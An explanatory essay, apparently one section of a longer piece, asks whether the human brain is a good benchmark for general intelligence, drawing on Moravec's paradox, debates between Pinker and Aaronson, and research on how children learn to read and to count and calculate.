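# Is the human brain a good benchmark for what general intelligence can achieve?

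## What does it mean to use the human brain as a benchmark?

A child needs years of school to master long multiplication, which a calculator does at once, yet she recognised her parents' faces long before anyone gave her a lesson. Psychologists and builders of artificial intelligence have drawn large conclusions from contrasts like this one. Some of them think that the brain is a makeshift tool for much of what the modern world counts as thinking, and that far better minds are possible. They conclude that human ability is a poor standard for general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task (how many is disputed). Others reply that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has seen, and so the natural standard. The answer depends partly on evolution, partly on engineering, and to a surprising degree on what "benchmark" means.

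### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that people find easy are often much harder to program than tasks that people find hard. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who stated it in a 1988 book. Moravec (1991) describes the history behind it in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s researchers attached cameras and robot arms to such computers, and the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. When Moravec wrote, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

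How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by the school method takes thirty-six single-digit products plus some carrying and adding. Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to match the human retina at detecting edges and motion, and the retina is only the first stage of vision. So a pupil stuck on a multiplication problem is doing far more computation to see the page than the problem requires. The retina figure is rough, and nerve cells do not execute computer instructions, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of many millions to reverse the comparison.

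Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well outlived those that did not, and large parts of the brain became efficient at that work. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The brain's versatile toolbox* (1997), dates the modern form and size of the brain to 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, well before writing. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 human generations, and for most of that time only a small minority could read. Natural selection favors antibiotic resistance in laboratory bacteria as strongly as any trait. Yet Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that hundreds of generations can pass before the resistant bacteria predominate. Selection never favored skill at long division that strongly, so evolution can have done very little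 to shape brains for it.

Erdil also argues that a skill's age alone is not enough to explain the paradox, because basic communication is an old skill and computers nonetheless exchange data far faster than people do. The skill must also have helped animals leave more offspring for most of the time it existed, and communicating well gives little advantage among animals that communicate badly. He suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge a skill's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. Mathematics looks harder than seeing because a few people are enormously better at mathematics than the rest, while nearly everyone sees about equally well.

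The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, and once they leave both out, the only tasks left are easy for one and hard for the other, which seem to confirm the paradox. Narayanan adds that computer vision, once a favourite example of what machines could not do, improved abruptly around 2012 and then dropped out of the discussion.

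This is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast which abilities machines will acquire next. It is a weaker objection to the claim about brains. Whatever tasks AI researchers had chosen to study, most people would still fail to calculate thirty-six products, even though their brains perform a billion operations without their noticing.

### Ceiling, existence proof, unit

Using the human brain as a ceiling means assuming that it is roughly the most any mind could achieve. Using it as an existence proof means making the much weaker claim that at least this much intelligence is physically possible, since about a kilogram and a half of ordinary matter already has it. Using it as a unit means measuring other minds relative to human performance.

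A thing can be excellent in one of these roles and useless in another. The horse is a good unit of power but useless as a ceiling on it. Engineers have rated engines in horsepower since the age of steam, and the unit still works for a car engine that outpulls a hundred horses. Birds were a good existence proof for flight, since anyone in 1890 could see from them that a thing heavier than air could stay up. But they were a poor guide to how fast an aircraft could go, and airlines don't use them as a unit for rating aircraft.

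Different evidence bears on each use of the brain as a benchmark. A single better mind would refute the claim that the brain is a ceiling. Human errors don't weaken the brain's role as an existence proof, because whatever the brain does get right is still possible. A unit of measurement has to be reasonably steady, and the brain has not been a steady one. Moravec estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Measured against people, the same machine's ratings differed by a factor of a trillion. In *The Great Flood* (1997), Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks, and computer performance as slowly rising water.

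People switch from one sense of "benchmark" to another without noticing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says in Harry Stebbings's interview *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* that the brain is the only existence proof of general intelligence, and in the next sentence that this makes it the bar for artificial general intelligence. An existence proof shows that a level of intelligence is achievable, but setting the bar at that level requires a further reason.

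### The argument from training

The reasoning that leads from the schoolroom to superhuman minds has six steps. Call it the argument from training.

1. Brains need long instruction to read, calculate and reason by explicit rules.
2. Even after the instruction, most people do these things slowly and with errors.
3. The cause is that brains evolved for other work. It is not that these tasks lie near the limit of any mind.
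4. So brains are not near the limit of possible intelligence.
5. So engineers can build far better artificial minds.
6. So human cognition is not a meaningful standard for intelligence.

Several writers have stated parts of this argument. Pinker comes closest on the opening steps, in *Out of Our Depths*, chapter 13 of *The Blank Slate* (2002). He observes that children learn to walk, talk and recognise objects without going to school, although these are much harder tasks than reading or adding. They need school for written language, arithmetic and science because people invented those too recently for any inborn knack to have evolved. People's innate number sense handles one, two and three exactly and estimates the rest. Pinker thinks people have no inborn faculty at all for modern physics, genetics, economics and most of mathematics, so learners rely on analogies and combine parts of other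 faculties. Their understanding tends to be uneven and shallow. Sometimes innate intuitions interfere, as when students have to unlearn an intuitive physics of "oomph" before they can learn Newton's. Geary (2024), in *The Evolved Mind and Modern Education*, likewise treats writing and mathematics as evolutionary novelties that children now need schools to acquire.

William Shanks, whom Moravec cites, is a good illustration of step 2. Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but he made a mistake that left every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months.

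The argument depends most on step 3, which is secure for calculation but less so for the rest. In an open letter on education that Edge published, Pinker says schoolwork is "far simpler" than seeing or speaking, and he judges simplicity by what people can program a computer to do. That test supports his claim about arithmetic. But his list of simple modern problems also includes understanding science and the mechanics of a complex society, where the test gave him no support because no program of the time came near doing either. Narayanan gives other reasons to doubt step 3. He says reasoning may be new but may not exist apart from the old machinery of perception and common sense that it builds on. Its limits may also come from outside the head, since a legal argument has no quick and accurate check of the kind that chess provides, and a doctor can know only what medicine has found out so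 far. Those limits would apply to an artificial mind as well. If Narayanan is right, reasoning in open-ended fields is slow and faulty partly because of the fields themselves, and step 3 holds for arithmetic but not for law or medicine.

### From the limits of brains to better machines

If step 3 is right at least about calculation, there is a simple argument for step 4. A human mind with a calculator's skill at numbers, and otherwise unchanged, would be better than an ordinary human mind, so the human mind is not the best possible. This argument is sound as long as adding the skill doesn't make the mind worse at something else. But it establishes only that some improvement is possible, and a person with a phone already has much of that improvement. The claim that brains are far from the limit is more interesting, but poor arithmetic can't establish it, because a brain could be bad at recent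 tasks and close to the best possible at ancient ones. Moravec himself says that the nervous system does its older work extremely well.

The stronger claim needs other evidence, which Luke Muehlhauser offers in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011). He writes that the human level is an accidental and temporary marker, not a natural plateau for intelligence, and that evolution left it there because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through a birth canal. Nerve fibres carry signals at seventy-five metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. Muehlhauser also mentions irrational belief and superhuman arithmetic, but his argument doesn't depend on how much schooling people need. Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument, suggesting that humans may be the stupidest possible species able to start a technological civilisation.

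The distance is harder to quantify. In the third chapter of his 1998 book, Moravec guessed that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, which hardly anyone else could match. That would leave a great deal of room for improvement. However, the guess depends on an estimate of the brain's total computing power, and Moravec then treats the agreement between the two as support for the estimate, so the figure is more suggestive than informative.

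Step 5 moves from what is possible to what people can make, so it needs a further premise about engineering. The clearest dispute over that premise is an exchange between Pinker and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which began over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker held that intelligence is the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

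Aaronson imagined a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain could do this, so such a program is possible in principle. Whether anyone can build it is then "merely" an engineering question. Aaronson acknowledged that nobody knew the answer, and that one could consistently believe such a program was millennia away.

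Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up makes little difference in a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity, and that what matters is knowing where to look. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein already knows where to look, because he has Einstein's talent for it as well as the extra speed. Aaronson seems right about this. But Pinker's other point still holds. Thinking faster doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials, so a fast thinker must wait for them. In Aaronson's own version of the story, Einstein waits an excruciatingly long subjective time for his results.

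They resumed the next month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word for a bundle of things that people can imagine but no single mechanism provides. Aaronson asked why, if the only question was physical possibility, anyone should expect the brain to be near the limit. He argued that the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted its size, and that nothing in the ancestral environment rewarded an understanding of algebraic number theory. This is a short version of steps 3 and 4, again without the comparison to schoolchildren. Pinker answered with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which are possible but extremely difficult to make and of doubtful benefit. He also gave driving as a simple goal that had absorbed huge investment and still looked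 years if not decades off. By January 2026 Narayanan, who is not an enthusiast for superhuman machines, was describing self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. One forecast that aged badly does not settle the general question, but it does show that step 5 depends on evidence about the record and costs of engineering, which facts about schoolchildren do not supply.

Step 6 does not follow from step 4. If brains are far from the limit of possible intelligence, they are a bad ceiling, but they could still serve as an existence proof or as a unit, just as horsepower remained a unit after the jet engine was invented. Moravec, for example, holds something close to steps 2 to 5. He thinks people reason poorly for evolutionary reasons and expects machines to overtake them, yet he measures his computers against the brain, which he rates at ten trillion operations per second.

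Pinker calls human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems", which sounds like step 6, but he uses "benchmark" to mean something closer to a pattern to copy. Natural selection gave people a tangle of goals, including comfort, status, curiosity and the well-being of those they love, and he sees no more reason for an engineer to copy those goals than to copy the fragile human body. His argument doesn't depend on arithmetic or limits. He is also unlikely to accept steps 4 and 5, because both place intelligence on a single scale, and he denies that there is one.

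## How much training does a brain need to read?

Reading is usually the first example given in the argument from training. The argument's first two steps are that people need long instruction and that they still perform poorly afterwards. Researchers have good evidence on how far both steps hold for reading, because they have scanned children repeatedly as they learned and compared adults who went to school with adults who never did.

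### What a beginner has to learn

*Well Played! Promoting Phonemic Awareness Training Using EdTech*, a paper on a Brazilian reading game, points out that children do not learn to read merely by having books around them. A six-year-old beginner has learned to talk from ordinary conversation and already knows thousands of words, but she cannot yet connect the marks on a page to those words.

A child learning to read first has to notice that words are made of separate sounds. This is less obvious than it seems to a literate adult, because sounds overlap in running speech, and a child can say "cat" for years without noticing that it has three. Psychologists test for this by asking children to remove a sound, such as the first one in "cat". Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, gave tasks like this to ten French children throughout their first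 year of school, and scores rose with time in school. Learning to read may also improve how children hear speech. *Phonemic Training Modulates Early Speech Processing in Pre-reading Children* describes earlier work which found that children who could read were more sensitive to the details of speech sounds than children who could not, although a short course of training with a few letters gave no clear result.

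Next she has to learn which letters stand for which sounds, and most of the useful teaching seems to happen at this step. A meta-analysis cited in *Unveiling the Mysteries of Dyslexia*, a report on a long-running Finnish project, found that among treatments for children with reading disabilities, only those that taught letter sounds and decoding had statistically significant effects on reading and spelling. The visual system makes this step harder because people naturally treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing. That works well for cups and tigers, but *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* explains that it also makes b and d look like the same letter, so a beginner has to unlearn the habit for print.

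The difficulty of this step also depends on the language. Seymour, Aro and Erskine compared first-year readers across European spelling systems in 2003 and found children learning in English far behind the others. English spelling is irregular, so the code takes longer to learn. For example, "though", "through" and "tough" end in the same four letters but have three different vowel sounds. Children in England and Scotland also start primary school at five, when most others start at six or seven, and the age gap may explain part of the result. But English-speaking children need much of their training because of how English is spelled, so anyone who generalises from their classrooms will overestimate how hard reading is for brains.

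Finally, she has to learn to read quickly. Sounding out a word letter by letter is slow and takes up attention that she needs for the meaning. With practice she begins to recognise common groups of letters, and then whole words, at a glance. This skill is partly separate from decoding. *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations* reports that, in children followed for four years, the brain's response to written words grew as they became more accurate at naming familiar words on sight. The response was not related to their ability to read made-up words, which a child can only do by sounding them out. Similarly, all ten French children had mastered most of the letter-sound code by the end of the first year, but the fastest read 54 words a minute and the slowest 16.

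A child can sound out "parliament" without understanding what one is. A common model, the simple view of reading, treats reading comprehension as the product of decoding and understanding of spoken language, so a reader who entirely lacks either one comprehends nothing. Understanding of spoken language comes from years of listening, though to far fewer words than an AI language model trains on, and later from general knowledge. When adults do badly on a reading test, it therefore helps to check which of the two abilities is low.

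### How many hours it takes

Children in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, must receive an average of 7,642 hours of instruction over nine years of primary and lower secondary school, according to *How much time do students spend in the classroom?*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 education report. Reading, writing and literature take up 25% of the 4,560 primary hours and 14% of the 3,082 lower secondary hours, or about 1,570 hours in all.

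This figure is too high for learning to read, because much of the time goes on composition, grammar and novels, which children study once they can already read. The figures at age seven are more informative about beginners, at 28% of 779 hours, or about 220 hours a year. The original figure also leaves out homework, bedtime stories and everything children read in other lessons, which makes it too low. And required hours reflect what governments consider necessary, which may differ from what a brain needs. Polish children learn to read with 5,304 required hours of schooling, less than half of Australia's 11,000.

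Before school, none of the French children read more than seven words a minute. They averaged 33 after one year and 59 after two, above the French norm of about 37 for the end of the second year. In an analysis that included both age and time at school, time at school predicted reading speed and age did not. The study had only ten children, so this at most suggests that the improvement came from teaching rather than from growing older.

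Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-speed studies found that adults read silently at well over 200 words a minute. That figure is only roughly comparable with the children's speeds, because the children were reading lists of unconnected words aloud. Still, a child who learns to decode words within a year or so clearly needs several more years to read like an adult. Presumably most of that time is practice, because lessons in decoding end long before then.

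Learning to read in 1,600 hours takes far less experience than learning to see or talk. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has been awake for more than 25,000 hours by her sixth birthday, and she has spent nearly all of that time looking at things and much of it listening to people. Reading is different because someone has to arrange the experience. Step 1 is therefore right that brains need instruction to read, but that doesn't show that reading takes an unusual amount of learning.

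### What changes in the brain

Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for it. Yet all adults who can read have a small patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, that responds to written words, whatever script they learned. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area.

The leading explanation is neuronal recycling, a hypothesis of the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen that a cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for something related. Those circuits must be "sufficiently close to the required function" (Dehaene and Cohen, quoted in *A cultural side effect*) and plastic enough to change. The word area seems to qualify. It is connected to language areas, handles the fine detail at the centre of vision, and responds to places where lines meet, which help us recognise objects and are common in letters. People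 may have settled on letter shapes that their brains were already good at telling apart.

In a well-known 2010 study, Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who had never learned to read, adults who had learned as adults and adults who had gone to school as children. The word area responded to print in proportion to reading speed. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* recounts that the same area responded to faces in illiterate adults, while good readers processed faces more on the right side of the brain. Most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

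A comparison between groups cannot show that reading caused the differences, because people who never went to school differ from the rest in many other ways, such as having lower intelligence test scores, which schooling raises. Studies that follow the same person over time provide better evidence. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes one illiterate adult whose word area at first responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards. As the person learned to read, the response to words rose steadily along with reading performance. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, found that six months of literacy teaching changed the links between the visual cortex and deeper brain structures in adults who had been unable to read. So people can still learn to read after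 childhood.

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues followed the process most closely in children, scanning ten pupils about every two months from the end of kindergarten to the end of the first school year, and eight of them again a year later. In the scanner, the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. They pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared, a task meant to keep them looking whether or not they could read. Before school, no brain area responded more to words than to the other pictures. Frontal and temporal areas began to do so about two months after school started, and the word area after about four. Some frontal and parietal activity rose in the early months and then faded, which fits the idea that reading takes effort at first and then becomes automatic. Eight of the ten children ended up with a clear word area in the usual place, and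 one of the other two was the second-worst reader in the group.

### Does reading push anything out?

If learning to read made people noticeably worse at recognising faces, that would suggest that the brain has little spare capacity, so each new skill weakens an old one. Early versions of the neuronal recycling hypothesis predicted this kind of competition.

There is some evidence for it. In the 2010 comparison, better readers had slightly weaker responses to faces on the left side of the brain but much stronger ones on the right. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of primary-school children in which some of the cortex that responded to limbs came to respond to words over several years.

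But the longitudinal scans of the French children are evidence against simple displacement. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found that before the children started school, the future word area had a weak preference for pictures of tools. It kept that preference and added a stronger response to words. The researchers, including Dehaene himself, revised the hypothesis and now propose that reading moves into cortex that is not yet firmly specialised and leaves established responses alone.

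Yeatman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether words compete with faces and objects for the same cells, a randomised trial with children of about five, just before they started kindergarten. One group spent two weeks learning letters, their sounds and how to blend them into words. The other followed the same timetable but studied spoken vocabulary, comprehension and grammar, with no print. If there is competition, a child's responses to faces and objects should fall as the response to words rises. In the group that learned letters, however, responses to words and to faces tended to rise together. The two groups did change differently, but mainly because the response to words fell in the group taught without print, which no theory predicted. Two weeks may also be too short for competition to appear, since the study that found responses to words growing as responses to limbs shrank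 covered years.

In 2019, Hervais-Adelman and colleagues studied the long-term effects of learning to read in adults who ranged from illiterate to highly literate. They found that readers' brains did not respond less to faces and other pictures, and in early visual areas they responded more. Results from behavioural tests are mostly consistent with this. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* reports a large study of children in which learning to read had no detectable effect on general visual skills.

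The clearest drawback of learning to read is small and comes from having to tell b from d. To do this, people must stop treating mirror images as the same. *A cultural side effect* reports a study in which adults judged whether two pictures showed the same familiar object. Mirror-image pictures interfered with readers' judgements but had almost no effect on those of illiterate adults.

There is good evidence for the weaker form of the hypothesis, that reading builds on circuits that already did something similar, but not for the stronger form, that reading displaces whatever was there before. *The reading brain* proposes that the word area adapts existing circuits for naming, meaning and speech sounds, instead of giving up one visual job for another. It also notes that the area's original functions do not disappear when people learn to read, so defenders of the stronger form have to explain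 where those functions went. On present evidence, learning to read gives the brain a large new skill with very little loss of its old ones.

### Some of it is quick

Learning to read takes years, but some of the steps take only hours or days. In 2010 Brem and colleagues gave preschool children a computer game that paired letters with speech sounds. A few hours of play improved their knowledge of letters and started a visual specialisation for print, according to *(Swiss) GraphoLearn*, which describes a later version of the game. In a trial by Yeatman and colleagues, children had letter lessons for three hours a day for ten days. Afterwards they knew more letters and could sound out more three-letter nonsense words, while the children in the other group had made no progress on either.

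A brain can pick up the principle of an alphabet in a few hours, but takes a long time to make reading automatic. After thirty hours of training, the region that would become the word area still did not respond more to words than to faces or cars. The French children needed about four months of school to develop that stronger response to words, and two years to read 59 words a minute.

In 2012, Grainger and colleagues trained baboons, for food, to tell four-letter English words from non-word letter strings. Over many thousands of trials the animals became fairly accurate. They also did better than chance on words they had never seen, so they had learned something about which letter combinations are typical of English, beyond memorising particular strings. This shows that an ordinary primate visual system can do part of what reading requires without any language, as one would expect from neuronal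 recycling.

The baboons were not reading, though. They knew no spoken English, so they could not learn how the words sounded or what they meant. They could only gather statistics about letters, one trial after another. A child already speaks the language, so once she knows which sounds the letters stand for, she can work out a written word on first sight and recognise it as one she has been saying since she was two. That is a large part of why she gets so far in a few hundred hours.

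### How well adults read

The claim in step 2 that most people still read slowly and with errors after all this training is wrong for decoding. A typical adult reads silently a good deal faster than people normally talk, and few people would say they recognise the word "dog" less reliably than they recognise a dog. A typical adult also finds it hard to look at a familiar word without reading it.

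In the 2023 cycle of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, roughly a quarter of adults in the participating countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. An adult at Level 1 can find a clearly marked piece of information in a short text but has trouble with anything longer or less direct. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* reports that 12% of adults in Germany, 9% in France and 16% in the United Kingdom left school several years behind in literacy and typically cannot understand even short sentences.

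The limits of the brain probably explain rather little of adults' poor reading. Adults in Finland and Japan score far above adults in Chile, and nobody thinks their brains differ by that much. The OECD's *Education at a glance 2025* points out that educational attainment has risen across the OECD while adult literacy in most countries has stagnated or fallen, and brains cannot have deteriorated in a decade. Migration may explain part of the trend, because many migrants take the test in a second language, but a low score in a second language doesn't show a limited capacity to read. Theories of functional illiteracy mostly concern truancy, unsuitable teaching and neglect at home. The surveys also measure comprehension, and an adult who can't follow a dense page about pensions might well not follow it when it is read aloud.

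Dyslexia is different because children who have it struggle to read accurately and fluently despite normal intelligence and adequate teaching. It affects somewhere between 5% and 17% of children and may last into adulthood. *Dyslexia—Early Identification and Prevention*, from the same Finnish project, reports that scalp recordings from newborns help to predict which children will have difficulty reading. Schools can't have caused these early differences. For this minority, step 2 does describe a limit of the brain, or at least of the brain together with ordinary teaching.

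Reading therefore supports the argument from training less than its place at the top of the list suggests. Step 1 holds in that almost nobody learns to read without teaching. The teaching takes a long time mainly because fluency requires practice, and in English because the spelling is irregular. Step 2 fails for decoding in most adults. It is closer to the truth for comprehension of difficult texts, but that shortfall has much to do with vocabulary, knowledge and schooling, which a brain that had evolved for reading would also need. Arithmetic is a better candidate for a skill that stays slow and unreliable after years of lessons.

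## How much training does a brain need to count and calculate?

*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that babies seem able to tell a small group of objects from a much larger one within hours of birth. Children usually can't hand over exactly six toys on request until they are three or four, and many teenagers still get long division wrong. Arithmetic builds on abilities that nobody teaches, so we need to know the limits of those abilities to judge how much training arithmetic takes.

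### What comes without teaching

People and many animals can compare large quantities without counting. Psychologists attribute this to the approximate number system, which gives a rough impression of how many things are present. Its errors follow Weber's law, so how easily someone can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference.

Psychologists usually measure this ability with the Weber fraction, which is the difference between the closest two numbers a person can tell apart, divided by the smaller number. Someone who can only just tell 5 dots from 7 has a Weber fraction of (7 − 5)/5, or 0.4. According to *Why do we differ in number sense?*, the fraction falls from about 1.0 at six months to about 0.11 in adults. A six-month-old can therefore only just tell 8 from 16 (8/8, or 1.0). A typical adult can just about tell 8 from 9 (1/8, or 0.125), but not 15 from 16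 (1/15, or about 0.07).

The threshold is gradual. A standard model, set out in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, treats the impression of a number *n* as a bell curve centred on *n*, with a spread of *w* times *n*, where *w* is the Weber fraction. Larger numbers have wider curves, so neighbouring ones overlap more. The chance of picking the larger of two sets is then

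$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *w* is 0.11, an adult gets 8 against 16 right practically every time and 15 against 16 about 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. (Researchers define the fraction in slightly different ways, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

People seem to use a separate system for very small sets. They can see at once exactly how many objects are on a table, but only up to three or four, as *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* explains. *Impaired large numerosity estimation and intact subitizing in developmental dyscalculia* describes infants who could tell 10 items from 30 but could not tell apart small sets that differed by the same proportion, which is hard to explain if one system handles both small and large sets.

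Without any teaching, a person can represent small numbers exactly but larger ones, such as seven or sixteen, only approximately. Practice and age help only a little. The approximate system becomes more precise until about the age of thirty, according to *Mathematics Competence Level*, but even then it is too imprecise for keeping a shop's accounts.

### Learning what "three" means

A two-year-old who recites "one, two, three, four, five" may not know what most of the words mean. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed this in the early 1990s by asking children to give a puppet a specific number of toys. Some children gave one toy when she asked for one, and a handful when she asked for any other number. Months later the same children could also give two, then three. When she asked children how many toys were in a row they had just counted correctly, the younger ones often just counted again.

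After learning what "three" or sometimes "four" means, the child can suddenly produce a set of any size she can count to. She has grasped that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. Wynn estimated that children take about a year to reach this point after they learn that counting words refer to numbers. That is surprisingly long, because children at that age pick up several new words a day, often after hearing them only a few times.

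Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, explains the sudden change as an analogy. The child first learns "one", "two" and "three" as labels for sets that she can already see exactly. Then she notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and extends the rule to words for sets too large to see exactly. In 2008 Barbara Sarnecka and Carey tested this by putting five objects in a box, adding one or two more, and asking whether there were now six or seven. Children who could use counting to produce a set tended to answer correctly, while those still learning the words one by one did not. However, Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found in 2012 that many children who could count out sets still failed similar questions, especially about larger numbers. Children probably take a few more years to learn the general rule that every number has a next one.

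How long this takes depends on what the child hears. Sarnecka and colleagues found that children learning Japanese, whose nouns usually have no plural form, learned "one" later than children learning English or Russian. In 2014, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues found that children of the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, went through the same stages in the same order as American children, but years later. This learning is a form of instruction even though it happens outside school, because the child is learning a list that other people invented and keep repeating to her.

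### Adults without number words

Growing up does not seem to be enough to give people exact numbers above four, because adults who speak a language with few number words have trouble with them. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon tested up to seven adults of the Pirahã, a small hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language was thought to have words only for "one", "two" and "many". He laid out up to ten familiar objects, such as batteries, and asked them to match the number. They were nearly always right for two or three, but they became less accurate with larger sets, and the size of their errors grew in proportion to the size of the set, as Weber's law predicts.

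In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues tested 14 adult speakers of the same language, using spools of thread and balloons. The adults were almost perfect when they could put one balloon beside each spool. They made errors when they had to lay the balloons out at a right angle to the spools, or when the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a can. The language also has fewer number words than Gordon believed. When Frank's team showed speakers a set shrinking from ten objects to one, the speakers began to use the supposed word for "one" when as many as six objects were left, so it means something closer to "few".

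The two studies disagree about simple matching. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the matching task in other villages in 2012 and found errors, as Gordon had. They pointed out that some of the people Frank's team tested had earlier been taught invented number words. So it is unclear whether people without number words can match larger sets exactly, even when both sets are in view. All the researchers agree that people without number words cannot remember an exact number above three or so. English speakers also do this poorly when they can't use words. In a later study, Frank and colleagues gave American adults a verbal task to do while matching sets, and the Americans made the same kind of errors as the Pirahã.

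Pierre Pica and colleagues studied 55 speakers of Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, in 2004. It has number words up to about five, and speakers use even "four" and "five" loosely. The speakers did about as well as ten French adults at roughly comparing and adding large sets of dots. They also saw some dots go into a can and some come out, and had to say whether none, one or two were left. They did well when up to three dots went in, but much worse as that number rose to eight, even though the answer was never more than two.

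Apart from their vocabulary, the Pirahã and Mundurukú also differ from Boston students in having little use for exact numbers, and most of those tested had little or no schooling. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues largely accounted for these other differences by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. They held up fingers to show quantities, but above three they were often off by one or two, and they could not reliably match sets larger than three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did the same tasks without trouble. Four people is a small sample, but the result fits the Amazonian ones. Apparently, a person has to learn a counting system, not just live in a society that uses numbers.

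### Did number evolve?

In 2017, researchers disputed in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* whether any of this amounts to an evolved capacity for number. The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that it does not. In his view, numbers are exact and symbolic, while infants and animals have only a rough sense of quantity, which he proposed calling "quantical". Many languages, including most of those of Aboriginal Australia, have no exact number words above about five, which would be odd if evolution had given everyone a capacity for number. Animals' judgements of dots obey Weber's law, but so do judgements of brightness and loudness, so this doesn't show that the animals are dealing in numbers. A skill can also depend on an evolved ability without having evolved itself, as cycling depends on a sense of balance.

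Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist, replied that the capacity is much too widespread and useful to dismiss. Wild animals use quantity when they choose a larger patch of food or avoid a larger group of rivals. He and others have found brain cells that respond most to a particular number of items, even in monkeys never trained to judge number. He thinks symbolic arithmetic grows out of this older system. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* adds the further reason that people and monkeys perform very similarly and use corresponding parts of the brain.

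Much of this dispute is about what the word "number" means. The remaining question is whether natural selection favoured sensitivity to number itself or whether that sensitivity is a by-product of good vision. In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained an artificial neural network only to reproduce pictures of sets of objects, and some of its units came to respond to how many objects there were. This result makes the by-product explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show how animals acquired the ability.

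Step 3 of the argument from training does not depend on who is right. Nieder accepts that exact arithmetic with symbols is a cultural invention, and the animal evidence supports this. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* concludes that discriminating numbers without symbols is always estimation. If the older system helps children learn arithmetic, as neuronal recycling would suggest, it helps with a task it did not evolve to do.

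### Forty-seven times eighty-six

A child who can count still has to learn to calculate. She can add on her fingers, but most schools teach multiplication by having her memorise a table. Human memory is poorly suited to this because the same few digits recur in different combinations. For example, seven eights are 56, six nines are 54 and six eights are 48. Trying to recall one entry also brings its neighbours to mind. In the 1980s Jamie Campbell and colleagues found that most of the multiplication mistakes adults make are correct answers to a nearby problem, such as 48 or 63 for seven times eight.

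A memory that calls up similar cases helps a person recognise a friend who has had a haircut, but it is a hindrance with multiplication tables, where a similar answer is wrong. A computer stores each entry at its own address, so similar entries don't interfere with each other.

To multiply 47 × 86 by the usual school method, a person starts with the 6. Six sevens are 42, so they write 2 and carry 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the first row is 282. The second row starts with a zero. Eight sevens are 56, so they write 6 and carry 5. Eight fours are 32, and the carried 5 makes 37, so the second row is 3,760. Then they add the columns. Two and 0 make 2. Eight and 6 make 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. Two, 7 and the carried 1 make 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. Three and the carried 1 make 4, so the answer is 4,042.

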